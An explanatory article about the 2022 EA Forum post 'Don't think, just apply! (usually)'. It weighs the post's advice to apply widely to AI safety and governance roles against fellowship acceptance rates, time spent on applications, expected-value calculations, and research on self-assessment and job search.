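# "Don't think, just apply! (usually)": the case for applying widely to AI safety and governance roles

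## What does the post advise?

*Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, published on 12 April 2022 by Michael Aird and a co-author who signs as Akash, advises people who want to work in AI safety or AI governance to skip most of their deliberation and apply whenever they see an opening, such as a research job or a grant. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI governance is the neighbouring work on the laws, policies and institutions that steer how companies and governments build and use those systems. Some people spend hours deciding whether to apply for an opening in these fields. They read about the organisation, ask its staff what the work is like, guess at their odds and wonder whether they would move to another city.

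The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The advice covers jobs, grants, degree programmes and internships of many kinds, and the post mentions AI governance only as one example of a field. Both authors have worked in that field. Aird, who had earlier been a teacher and a stand-up comedian, worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and was co-leading its AI governance and strategy team by the end of August 2022, according to Moorhouse and Righetti's episode notes for a *Hear This Idea* interview with him. Akash came to AI governance from a PhD programme in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. The post omits his surname, but it is almost certainly Wasil, because Lawfare's contributor biography *Akash Wasil*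 gives a matching history.

Aird wrote the first draft quickly, and the two then edited and expanded it together. They warn in their authorship note that the post mostly reflects Aird's thinking, parts of which might be off, so "I" in the post refers to him.

### The stages of selection

The advice depends on how organisations in this area hire, which is in stages that each require more of the candidate than the last. The first stage is an application form, which usually requires a CV and some short answers. Candidates who pass then do one or more work tests, which are timed samples of the job's work and are sometimes paid. Vaidehi Agarwalla's *When in doubt, apply* (2022), a Forum post from three months before Aird and Akash's, gives a typical example in which a grantmaking organisation might ask a candidate to evaluate a sample grant. She notes that EA organisations often run several rounds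 of work tests, and that some of those she did took more than three hours at a sitting. The process usually also includes interviews and reference checks, and a few people get an offer at the end.

Fellowships tend to select applicants in a similar way. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually funded programme, often with a mentor, and many people enter AI safety or governance through one. Below, "hirer" means anyone who evaluates applications for a job, fellowship or grant.

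### The procedure

Michael and Akash lay out a routine that a person can follow for a whole year:

1. Aim for about 20 applications a year while looking for work, and about 5 a year even while planning to stay in the current role.
2. When an opening turns up, judge quickly whether it probably belongs among that year's 20 (or 5). The things to weigh are how much one would want the role, how good it would be, how likely one is to get it, and how much time the selection process would take.
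3. If the answer is "probably yes", apply, and give the matter no further thought.
4. Think hard only on reaching a long work test or an actual offer.

Aird says that 20 and 5 "feel pretty made up". They reflect what he did himself, with little reasoning behind them, and he is more confident in the procedure. He also thinks 50 applications in a year is probably too many, which makes the advice a good deal milder than its title. One reader commented that they had been ready to disagree, because applying takes a lot of time, but changed their mind on seeing the figures. They thought of themselves as selective and already agreed with 20 and 5.

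The smaller number, five, is for people who already have jobs. The post advises them to keep applying because one of the five may turn out to be worth a change of plan, and because they may learn a lot along the way or be able to defer an offer. A commenter who had spent years running hiring rounds, including some at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added that an application shows hiring managers that someone with a good job might leave it. Hiring managers often assume otherwise and have little time, so they do not contact some of their best prospects.

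The second step, considering the odds of getting the role, seems to contradict the post's advice elsewhere to skip estimating them. But the step takes only a glance, which is enough to tell a plausible opening from a hopeless one, and the post advises against refining that estimate. The post deliberately sets a loose standard, which is that people should end up applying to most of the roles they ought to apply to, without spending too long on the applications or on choosing among them.

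### Two decisions that look like one

People who agonise over an opening are usually asking themselves whether they want the job. Michael and Akash point out that applicants don't have to decide that yet. Applying commits them only to the time the application takes, and at each later stage they choose only whether to do the next work test or interview. They need to decide whether to take the job only if they get an offer, and most applicants to most openings never get one.

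As an invented example, suppose someone applies to 20 openings in a year and receives one offer. If they spend three hours per opening deciding whether they would accept, they spend 60 hours, 57 of them on jobs they are never offered. If they wait for an offer before deciding, they spend three hours, and they know more by then because they have done the work tests and met some of the staff.

Applying without deliberating first saves time only if the application is short. Someone who could rule out an opening with ten minutes' thought would be foolish to spend a full day applying for it. The post says in its opening lines that its advice assumes a quick initial application, which it says usually takes 30 to 120 minutes.

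The post bases the rest of its case on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, minus the time and effort of applying. The largest possible gain is the role itself. Applying also gives some evidence of personal fit, which is how well someone would do a kind of work compared with others who might do it. And it can build career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that help someone get or do later work. For example, an employer who has no place for a candidate may recommend them to someone else. Because the first stage takes little effort, these gains do not have to be large or likely to justify applying. Later stages take more, but only people whose odds have improved reach them, so it is worth recalculating the expected value at each stage.

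### What to skip and what to think about

The authors tell applicants not to spend much time on the following before they apply:

- reading at length about a particular opening
- going to question-and-answer sessions about it
- talking to people who work at the organisation
- working out their chances, or whether they would enjoy the job and be willing to move for it

"Don't think, just apply! (usually)" advises against deliberating before applying, for two reasons. Applicants who deliberate are speculating about something that an easy test would reveal, and they are preparing for a decision that will probably never come up. This advice no longer applies once someone has reached a work test that takes many hours or has an offer. It also doesn't apply to someone examining a role as a case study to learn about a whole line of work.

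The post also encourages thinking about which skills to develop and what kind of work to look for, such as research or operations, government or academia or a company, and AI governance or animal welfare. An hour spent on these questions improves every later choice in the search, while time spent on one vacancy is usually lost when the application is rejected.

They also make an exception for hirers who have unstated criteria. In those cases, it is worth finding out what the criteria are, and even ingratiating oneself where that works, which Aird plainly regrets. He thinks EA organisations seldom call for this, because they try to state what they want and then use work tests to see who can do it. He is an insider and offers no data for this view. The exception may matter a good deal for people interested in AI governance, since the authors' list of places to look includes government, universities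 and corporations.

Much of the remaining advice is against self-screening, which is deciding not to apply because one expects to be rejected or to decline the offer. A start date two months too early is no reason to hold back, since either side may turn out to be flexible. A missing qualification is no reason either, because the candidate may still be the best available, or the organisation may reshape the role. Aird says in the comments that during his 2019 job search, one organisation changed what it was looking for to suit him.

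"Don't think, just apply! (usually)" comes closest to setting a threshold for applying with a guess that most hirers would welcome more applicants who have at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and at least a 10% chance of accepting an offer. If the two chances are independent, someone who just meets both minimums has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming an excellent hire. The post justifies this low threshold by arguing that a great hire is very valuable and that evaluating applicants is quick, since a two-hour work test takes around ten minutes to assess.

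### Applications compared with courses and projects

The post's boldest claim is that people who are still finding out what they are good at should usually start by making many applications to real jobs, grants and programmes. Michael and Akash would have them follow the common advice, which is to read, take a course or try a project of their own, only if they have time left over. People learn from a work test what the job consists of and whether they enjoy it, and how far they get in the process gives them an outside opinion of their ability. Michael and Akash grant that one rejection is weak evidence, because rejection is the normal result, but say that many rejections for the same type of role add up to decent evidence.

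The post does not compare the two routes systematically, and Aird's own history gives some support to the other one. In *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum*, Aird (2021) encouraged readers to write up research for the Forum. In a comment there, he said that his own posts and research, some of it independent, had improved his thinking and his network and seemed to have sped up his career, partly by giving other people evidence of what he could do. Someone without such evidence may pass few first screenings and so learn little from applying, since applicants learn most from the stages after the form.

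### Earlier and later versions of the advice

Aird had been giving this advice for at least a year. The 2021 notes grew out of calls with more than 30 people, many of them interested in research careers. One point he singled out was that people often apply to too few things, both ambitious and safe. One commenter on the 2022 post had heard the short version from him in a one-to-one session at a 2021 EA conference. The commenter had since applied for more roles than they otherwise would have, though fewer than he recommended, and was surprised by some of the resulting interviews.

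Agarwalla's post was out by mid-January 2022, and she thanked Aird, among others, for feedback. He and Akash later linked to it and said they mostly agreed with it. She too treats applications as a low-effort way to test fit, and she advises people to limit the time they spend on each one. But she is more cautious. She tells readers to apply only for jobs that interest them and that they have more than a 25% chance of accepting, whereas Aird guesses that hirers would be content with 10%. She also assumes her readers have already decided to look for EA roles, and she thinks most people, especially newcomers, would probably do better to explore more slowly while doing other things.

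Others later shared the advice. Moorhouse and Righetti listed the April post among the key links for their interview, released on 31 August 2022, which partly covered how to start looking for roles at research organisations. Wise's *Advice for early-career people seeking jobs in EA* (2024) included Agarwalla's version in a reading list for students and people early in their careers. In October 2025, Tristan, a Forum member, collected the site's career posts in *Every Forum Post on EA Career Choice and Job Search*, and one reader condensed part of the message to "apply widely but expect slow vetting".

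The advice had also become familiar enough to parody by 1 April 2024, when an account called ProbablyGoodCouple posted "Always think, never apply!", which the Forum lists on its *April Fools' Day* page. The parody reverses the original's advice. It advises readers to protect their self-image by never applying for anything, and to spend years on courses and independent projects instead. If they somehow get an offer, it advises them to ask at least 40 people what to do and to keep adjusting the weights in a decision matrix until all the options tie.

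In a July 2025 Forum discussion with recruiters, someone who had changed careers described following Aird's advice, burning out halfway through the search and then choosing applications more carefully. Aird replied that his opening lines had never been merely "just apply", and quoted them with the emphasis moved to the conditions. He wrote that people would ideally combine the advice with rules of thumb for choosing what to apply to, and with other ways of building career capital, such as courses and bootcamps. This was a more favorable view of courses than he had given in 2022. He expected that some people had taken the advice too far, perhaps after reading only the title, but he thought the post had been a useful nudge on balance.

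## Is an application worth the time when few people are accepted?

Most applications fail, so sending many of them makes sense only if each one takes little time. Fellowships in AI safety and governance now accept few applicants. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London for about 25 people, accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. MATS, a larger AI safety research fellowship that pairs fellows with mentors, accepted 33% in summer 2022, its first round of open applications, but only 4.3% in summer 2025 and 5.7% in summer 2026.

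The 4.3% acceptance rate is a share of everyone who submitted the first form, so it is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to start an application. Among those who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%.

### Where MATS applicants drop out

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts for summer 2026:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
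|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

A stream is a research group led by one or more mentors. Streams followed up with applicants mostly by inviting them to a work test or an interview, then ranked the ones they wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

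The odds were worse for policy work. Of the 445 people who chose the Policy & Strategy track, 201 reached stream review, 30 made a ranking and 17 (3.8%) got an offer. In Technical Governance, 20 of 373 (5.4%) got an offer. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of these offers may have been for other kinds of work.

The counts come from MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. MATS based the analyses on internal records from five cohorts to help plan the next cohort. No author's name appears on the site. Its technical notes refer to a "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, both typical of work with an AI coding agent, so an agent probably did at least part of the analysis.

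MATS's pages also give different figures for how many people reached stream review. In the general description, about 600 top scorers advance. The funnel shows 804 people, of whom 638 had chosen the empirical track, but MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts 791 in that track alone. Extra routes explain some of the excess over 600. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 133 people advanced on recommendations for particular streams and 14 on high coding scores. The 638 is based on the furthest stage recorded for each person, whereas the 791 includes anyone with a list of chosen streams.

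The numbers at the start and end of the selection process are more reliable. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 2,210 completed applications, or 2,203 without seven duplicates, and the pages give the same figures for how many people the streams engaged and ranked. So the 5.7% is fairly reliable, but the 804 is approximate.

### How long an application takes

Michael and Akash assumed an initial application of 30 to 120 minutes. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag recorded the hours spent on seven AI safety programmes in the 2025–26 season, which allows a check:

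| Programme | Written application (hours) | Later stages (hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 17 | 5 | Rejected after a work test |
| SPAR | 8 | 1 | Offer |
| Astra | 3 | 14.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 2 | 1.5 | Offer |
| LASR | 2 | 2 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| CHAI | 1 | 2 | No answer yet |
| MARS | 1 | 2–3 | Rejected in the second round |

The post's time range fits four of the seven applications. It is far off for SPAR, a part-time online programme, and for MATS, where yeedrag spent 4 hours on the general form and 13 on questions from individual streams, all before the coding test and the first invitations. The totals were 22 hours for MATS, 17.5 for Astra, 9 for SPAR and 3.5 for ERA. The whole season took about 60 hours and led to three offers. More hours did not mean better results. MATS took the longest and rejected yeedrag, while ERA was among the shortest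 and made an offer, though yeedrag believed it accepted only about 1% of applicants.

Later applications should take less time than the first, because some of the work can be reused. Other programmes' questions were similar to those on the MATS form, so yeedrag pasted in polished answers, and Astra accepted the same coding score and references. One commenter on Michael and Akash's post saved a lot of time by keeping all past answers in a single document.

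MATS has since moved much of the work to later stages. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) shortened its general application to one or two hours and gave further evaluations only to people who advanced. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS told applicants to set aside "a few hours" for the first stage, and more if they applied to several tracks. That stage included two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Only some applicants later took the coding assessment, which takes another three to five hours.

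In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant accepted into the autumn 2026 cohort estimated that the first form took 2 hours and the whole process 35 to 40. Stream questions took 20 to 25 of those hours, and eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an earlier applicant recorded spending 31 hours in 2024 and received twelve interview invitations and five acceptances. Both got unusually far, and people who get far are probably more likely to publish an account, so these totals are well above what a typical applicant spends.

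A rough calculation gives a better idea of the average. The autumn 2026 applicant thought that a similar person could manage with 24 hours: 2 for the form, 4 for tests, 12 for stream questions and 6 for interview preparation. In summer 2026, 90% of applicants passed the first screen, 36.5% reached stream review and 23.6% got a work test, an interview or similar attention. Weighting each block of hours by the share of people who would reach it gives

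2 + (0.90 × 4) + (0.365 × 12) + (0.236 × 6) ≈ 11 hours.

The estimate of 11 hours is very loose, because the hours and the pass rates come from different cohorts and only some tracks have the tests. But it is still several times as long as the form takes. Since nine in ten people pass the first screen, it spares few weak applicants the later work, and they learn little about their chances from passing it. Applicants can stop at any point, but nobody gets an offer for the form alone, so someone who already knows they would not do the later stages has no reason to fill it in, except for the side benefits described below.

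The fellowship at GovAI, a research organisation that also trains people for careers in AI governance, spreads its demands differently. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* sets out three rounds for a three-month post in London with a £12,000 salary:

1. Candidates send a written application, and GovAI asks some of them to take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes.
2. Those who pass do a remote work test in August, for which GovAI pays them.
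3. Finalists have a remote interview in September while GovAI checks their references, and decisions follow in October.

The previous round, described in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, also had a paid work test. Payment matters because Michael and Akash tell applicants to stop and think at the work test. If the organization pays for those hours, the candidate gives up much less by continuing, and most of the unpaid work is the written application.

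### Pivotal's formula

In 2026 Pivotal published a calculator for people unsure whether its fellowship was worth an application. It uses this formula:

EV = P × (financial value + intangible value − counterfactual value) + information value − application cost

EV is expected value and P is the probability of acceptance. Financial value is what the fellowship pays, and counterfactual value is what the applicant would otherwise have earned. Intangible value covers career capital, contacts and the good the applicant expects to do. Information value is what the applicant learns by applying, and is fixed at £10. The application cost is the hours spent multiplied by what the applicant thinks an hour is worth.

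Pivotal works through two invented cases. The first is an undergraduate who has a 2% chance, values an hour at £20 and needs four hours to apply. The fellowship pays £7,500, the student adds £8,000 of intangible value, and the alternative is £3,000 of part-time work. The net prize is £12,500, so

EV = 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = +£180.

The second is an early-career professional with a 10% chance, whose time is worth £60 an hour. This person puts the intangible value at £10,000 and would give up £16,000 of salary, which leaves a net prize of only £1,500. With a three-hour application,

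EV = 0.10 × £1,500 + £10 − £180 = −£20.

Cutting the application to two hours raises the result to +£40. The professional has much less reason to apply than the student, despite being five times as likely to be accepted.

Applying makes sense if the probability of acceptance is at least (application cost − information value) ÷ net prize, the point at which EV is zero. For the student, this threshold is £70 ÷ £12,500, or about 0.6%. For the professional, it is £170 ÷ £1,500, or about 11%, if the application takes three hours, and about 7% if it takes two. At Pivotal's usual acceptance rate of 3%, only the student should apply. But neither knows their own probability of acceptance, and people may be poor at guessing it, which is the post's second premise.

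The intangible value is also a guess, and the professional's result depends heavily on it. The fellowship pays £8,500 less than the job, so if its intangible value were £8,000, the professional would be better off keeping the job. At £10,200 the three-hour application breaks even, and at £12,000 it is worth £180. Few people could say whether a fellowship's contacts and career capital are worth £10,000 or £12,000 to them. The calculation also counts only the salary from the current job, although a job can build career capital too. The student's result depends less on the intangible value. Without it, the result falls to +£20 and the break-even probability rises to about 1.6%.

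Both cases leave out the later stages, which at Pivotal are a short video interview, a work task for the mentor and a personal interview. Someone with a 10% chance of an offer has at least a 10% chance of doing all three. If these stages together took six hours, the professional's expected cost would rise by at least £36, nearly cancelling the £40 gain from the shorter application.

As a recruiter, Pivotal has an interest in getting more applications, and it pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. Its advice on using the calculator also favors applying. It tells people who feel that a "don't apply" result is wrong to trust their gut and apply, but it tells people who feel unsure about an "apply" result to trust the numbers. But Pivotal also describes someone who shouldn't apply, and it shortened its own form because of the calculator. The main part now takes most people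 under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor. If the whole application took an hour and a half, the professional would come out £70 ahead.

### What rejected applicants can gain

Pivotal values the information gained from applying at £10, which may be too low for some people. Aird applied for about 20 roles in 2019 and got two offers, both for jobs he had not thought he would suit. He says the other applications taught him about his skills and made people aware of him. Some organisations that had quickly turned him down later asked him to apply for more senior roles.

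A rejected application can still lead to a job, according to an Open Philanthropy hirer who commented on the post. When filling jobs, including for other organisations, the hirer searches the records of past applicants for people who meet particular criteria. Several unsuccessful applicants found work this way, including one who went to a think tank and soon afterwards to a very influential role in the White House. Open Philanthropy also hired some people it had rejected for the first role they tried. Being in the database takes no work beyond the first form, but the hirer advised people to keep applying because old records are a misleading guide to what someone wants now.

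A former hiring manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives similar examples in *Benefits of being rejected from CEA’s Online team*. One rejected candidate became a contractor doing much the same work they had applied to do. Two others received grants after the manager recommended or endorsed them. But most of these benefits go to people who nearly got the job. The manager sent finalists a page of comments and people who had done a work trial a paragraph or two. Those who failed the first stage got only a general reason, such as too little relevant experience.

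These are hirers' recollections of successes, and neither hirer says how many rejected applicants got nothing. Open Philanthropy's database must hold far more people than it has helped to place. Still, applicants have little to fear from a first-round rejection. The CEA manager, whose organisation received over 100 applications a month, would probably not remember them, and MATS says that earlier applications do not count against anyone. About 26% of its summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

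### Whether extra applications are worse ones

People presumably apply first to the openings that suit them best. If so, each further application should be less likely to succeed, and at some point sending more would not be worth the time. Vyborny, Garlick and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on Job Talash, a job-matching platform in Lahore, Pakistan (*Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, 2024).

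The researchers recruited 9,838 people from a survey of households across the city. Whenever new vacancies matched someone's qualifications and interests, the platform texted them a list. Everyone could apply by phoning the platform, but the call centre also rang a randomly chosen half to ask whether they wanted to apply. The callers gave the same information as the text and were told not to encourage anyone.

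The calls raised the share of matches that led to an application from about 0.2% to 1.5%, and the share of people who ever applied for anything from 21% to 44%. Of the extra applications, 5.9% led to an interview, compared with 6.3% of applications in the group that got only texts, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also weighted the interviews by how attractive the jobs were, taking account of pay, hours and commuting distance, and again found no clear decline.

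Money and time can't explain why people had not applied before, because calling to apply took almost none of either and the platform would ring back for free. Vyborny and colleagues think the obstacle was the mental effort of getting started, which might include paying attention to the message, fear of rejection or a habit of putting things off. On this account, some people in some months apply for nothing, however good the vacancy. A call from the platform gets them to apply for good jobs they would have missed, which offsets the weaker extra applications from people who were already active.

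This supports the post's view that people hold back from applications worth making. One commenter there said that EA employers should worry less about how long their forms take and more about how daunting the questions are. The commenter was about to skip some openings at Aird's own organisation because of a question about how best to spend $10 million on the long-term future.

The Lahore results apply only loosely to AI safety. Job Talash made each CV from a template, so applicants wrote nothing, while a MATS applicant may write thousands of words. The vacancies included security guards, salespeople and computer operators, and 31% of the group that got only texts were neither working nor looking for work at the start. People in that group sent an average of 0.23 applications through the platform, so the experiment mostly compares sending almost no applications with sending a few. It cannot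 show how returns change between the tenth application and the twentieth, and the researchers say that returns may be much lower at very high levels of search. In a further experiment that encouraged people to apply at random, the returns to extra applications fell sharply.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the extra interviews led to jobs. A later survey found employment one percentage point higher among people who got the calls, but the plausible range was from 2.8 points lower to 5 points higher. Fewer than half of the participants responded.

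SPAR has observational data from AI safety itself. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Assuming that applications succeed independently and that everyone sent the middle number for their group, the success rate per application was about 9% in the first group and 5% in the other two. People who applied to more projects were more likely to be accepted, but by less than the first group's rate would predict. They may also have differed in other ways, such as having broader interests or more free time.

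The gain from applying more widely may be smaller at MATS, which advises that applying to extra streams adds little. The autumn 2026 applicant who applied to nine streams despite this advice came to regret it. The applicant had about a week to answer all the questions, so time spent on less interesting streams left less for the answers that mattered most. The applicant now recommends applying to three to five streams.

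## Can applicants predict what they will be offered?

Michael and Akash say it is very hard to predict which offers one will get, so it is usually better to apply and find out. Applicants can easily predict that a programme with a 3% or 4% acceptance rate will probably reject them. Deliberating would be justified if they could also tell which openings gave them a better chance, because they could then send five well-chosen applications instead of 20.

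The post's main example is Aird's 2019 job search, in which both offers were for roles he had thought a poor match. He says he would have applied for neither if he had ruled out roles that didn't clearly suit him or that he wasn't sure he would accept. He was also wrong about his own preferences, since on reflection he would have been happy with either job. The job he took went on to help him reach the kind of role he had originally wanted.

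Aird had some reason to expect one of the two offers. Around July, he reached the end of a selection process but was unwilling to leave his job before the end of the year, which was partly why he didn't get the role. A related organisation, with some of the same people on its hiring committee, then invited him to apply for a similar role that started later, and made him an offer. By the time he applied for this second role, he had good reason to think he might succeed, but he knew this because he had applied for the first.

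One person's job search can show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are. Aird also applied for a very wide range of roles, so he had more scope to guess wrong than someone applying for 20 similar research jobs would.

The Open Philanthropy hirer who commented on the post had seen many more cases. The hirer wrote that people who get the job or reach the final stage often say they are surprised, and that they applied only because a friend told them to. But successful applicants should often be surprised even if their forecasts are accurate, because someone who correctly puts their chance at 5% and then gets the job has been lucky. A better test would be to ask applicants for their odds beforehand, then check whether those who said 20% succeeded more often than those who said 2%. The research below is less direct, since most of it concerns people's views of their own ability.

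### How well people judge their own ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure, such as a test score or a supervisor's rating. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as judging from someone's manner whether they are lying, to 0.63 for language competence.

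A correlation of 0.29 is weak. If self-ratings and ability both follow bell curves, about 59% of people in the top half for self-rating are also in the top half for ability, compared with 50% if the ratings were random.

The correlations most relevant to AI safety and governance work are lower still. They averaged 0.26 for vocational skills, 0.22 where someone judged performance subjectively, and 0.20 for highly complex tasks, compared with 0.32 for simple ones. Research is complex, and hirers mostly judge it subjectively. People rated themselves somewhat more accurately on specific abilities (0.28) than on general ones (0.18), so "could I do this kind of analysis?" is probably a better question than "am I good enough for AI safety?" Some of these comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan did not formally test the differences.

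Zell and Krizan also found that people who rated themselves after a task were hardly more accurate (0.29) than people who did so before it (0.27). This counts against Michael and Akash's claim in the post that applicants learn about their fit partly from how well they feel they did in a work test. Applicants are therefore likely to learn more from the hirer's verdict on a work test than from their own impression of it.

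The correlations also cannot show whether people tend to rate themselves too high or too low, because they would stay the same if everyone added two points to their self-rating. So this research supports the claim that self-assessment is unreliable, but not the claim that people who hesitate are usually better than they think.

### Guessing where the bar is

To predict an offer, applicants must judge their own ability and also guess how high the hirer has set the bar. *When to Apply?* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2021) separates these two beliefs. Its model compares the benefits and downsides of applying, much like Pivotal's formula. In the model, people's estimated chance of success rises with the gap between the ability they think they have and the ability they think the position requires. A qualified person can therefore decide not to apply because they underrate themselves or because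 they overestimate the requirement.

The researchers used Upwork, a site where employers hire freelancers, to test the effect of clearer requirements. Between August and November 2017 they posed as an employer and invited 1,083 freelancers in the United States to apply for one of two writing jobs, each expected to take an hour. The intermediate job paid $70 and the expert job $150. All the freelancers displayed a score on a management or analytical skills test. The researchers counted those who scored at or above a set threshold as qualified for the expert job, and just under a quarter did.

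Everyone invited read a general request for expertise, shown by education, experience and test scores. One randomly chosen group read nothing more. A second group also read that most successful applicants would probably score above the threshold, and a third read an explicit invitation to people with that score.

Only 6% of qualified women applied for the expert job when they saw the general wording, compared with 29% when they saw the explicit invitation. The share of qualified men who applied was between 19% and 23% in all three groups. The statement about successful applicants had a smaller effect on qualified women, and that effect could have been due to chance. The explicit invitation also cut applications from women below the threshold by about 9 percentage points. Together with the increase among qualified women, this suggests that many of the women had guessed wrongly about the bar.

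The headline result is based on only about 100 qualified women across the three groups, so 6% is about two people and 29% is about ten. In a separate online experiment, Coffman and colleagues found that clearer requirements made qualified women more hopeful of a promotion but no more willing to apply for it. The published version of the paper, *Whether to Apply*, however, reports that clearer requirements raised applications from qualified women both in a controlled setting and in the field, with mixed effects for men.

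Some people may avoid applying because they expect unfair treatment, whatever they think of their ability. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated labour market for a coding task. Candidates who did not fit the stereotype for such work applied more often when their résumés hid their gender and age.

Applicants cannot work out where the hiring bar is by thinking harder. The hirer knows, but applicants can find out only by being told or by applying. When an advert does give a specific requirement, reading it takes a minute and is worth doing.

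### Whether to search more widely

If people misjudge which jobs they could get, they may be looking at too few kinds of job. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, tested this with 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh, who came to a computer room once a week for 12 weeks to search real vacancies. For the first three weeks, everyone used a standard search page. The researchers then offered half of them a new page where they could enter the occupation they wanted and see related ones. The suggestions were occupations that people in the chosen occupation commonly move to, or that require similar skills.

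The group that got the suggestions looked at a wider range of occupations and had 44% more interviews than the other group. People who had been searching narrowly gained most, with about twice as many interviews as similar people without the new page. The gain was largest for those who had been unemployed for more than 80 days. People who had been searching broadly began to search a little more narrowly and showed no sign of getting more interviews.

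Belot and colleagues found no sign that the extra interviews led to more jobs. Their sample was too small to detect a modest effect, but they acknowledge that interviews in unfamiliar occupations may be less likely to end in an offer. The increase in interviews was less robust overall than among narrow searchers.

Requiring unemployed people to search more broadly worked badly in the Netherlands. *Empirical Evaluation of Broader Job Search Requirements for Unemployed Workers* (van der Klaauw and Vethaak, 2023) studied 132,177 people who had received unemployment benefits for six months. The benefits agency assigned about 90% of them to a programme that invited them to an extra meeting with a caseworker about their search. A caseworker who thought someone was searching too narrowly could order them to apply for other kinds of job, often starting with two vacancies that the caseworker picked.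 These jobs might be in another sector, pay less, require less education or involve a longer commute.

The programme as a whole helped people find work sooner, but the order to search more broadly made them less likely to find work. To separate the two effects, the researchers relied on some caseworkers giving the order much more often than others, and on the agency assigning people to caseworkers more or less at random within each office. This method works only if the stricter caseworkers did not differ in other ways that affected people's chances of finding work. The researchers found that how often caseworkers gave the order was unrelated to how often they used their other tools.

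Van der Klaauw and Vethaak argue that the Dutch rule made people search in ways that suited them less. If so, jobseekers know something useful about where they are likely to be hired, and overriding that knowledge does harm. The Edinburgh page used data on where similar people had gone to suggest more options, and left the decision to the jobseeker. Michael and Akash's advice is closer to this, since it is voluntary and asks people to apply for what looks best to them. Padding out a list of 20 with openings that hold little interest would be closer to the Dutch rule.

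### How noisy selection is

If selection were noisy, even applicants who knew exactly how good they were would struggle to predict their results. MATS looked into this by comparing fellows' applications with mentors' later ratings of their domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the field.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three cohorts before summer 2026. The features included education and coding-test scores and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores on criteria such as research independence and publications. Together, the features explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the first cohort, 34% in the second and 26% in the third. The accompanying text gives "<25%" for every cohort, which is wrong for the second and third.

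These figures are rough. The data cover only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, and a model with several features will fit so few people partly by chance, which makes the features look more informative than they are. But the data include only people MATS admitted, and the same features might explain more if weaker applicants had also taken part and been rated. The ratings are imperfect too, since MATS found that the four scores mostly moved together, as if mentors were recording one overall impression.

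MATS's coding test predicted admission but not how well fellows performed. In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, MATS reports that a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Among fellows, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

MATS treats this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants. The evidence may be weaker, because people who got in despite a low coding score probably had other strengths, which would raise their ratings and could hide a real benefit of coding skill. Either way, a good researcher who judged their own research ability correctly could still have lost a place because of a coding score.

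Mentors also want different things. MATS found that mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, highly valued mathematics and research skills. Mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The same person can therefore be a much stronger candidate for one stream than for another.

### Why the results are not random

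Selection at MATS still follows a pattern that applicants could partly foresee. In summer 2026 language models graded each applicant for the empirical track, and MATS combined the grades into a composite score: 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. MATS then divided the 1,683 applicants into five groups of about equal size by score:

| Composite score | Reached stream review | Ranked by at least one stream |
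|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 29.7% | 2.7% |
| Middle fifth | 31.2% | 3.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 57.9% | 8.4% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% |

The highest-scoring fifth of applicants included about 97 of the 147 people that streams ranked. A weak score almost ruled a person out, and applicants know much of what goes into the score, such as their research experience.

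Part of this pattern is automatic, because MATS used the score to decide who reached stream review, so mentors rarely saw low scorers. Across the whole track, a ranked applicant had a higher score than an unranked one 82% of the time. Among those who reached stream review, the score predicted ranking less well. The figure there was 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that low scorers had almost no chance even after reaching stream review, but its figures do not support this. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 30% of the third tenth, 2% of the fourth and 38% of the highest. The score therefore separated likely from unlikely candidates well across the whole pool, but was much worse at predicting which of the stronger ones a mentor would want. This fits the post's advice to judge an opening quickly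 and not try to refine the estimate.

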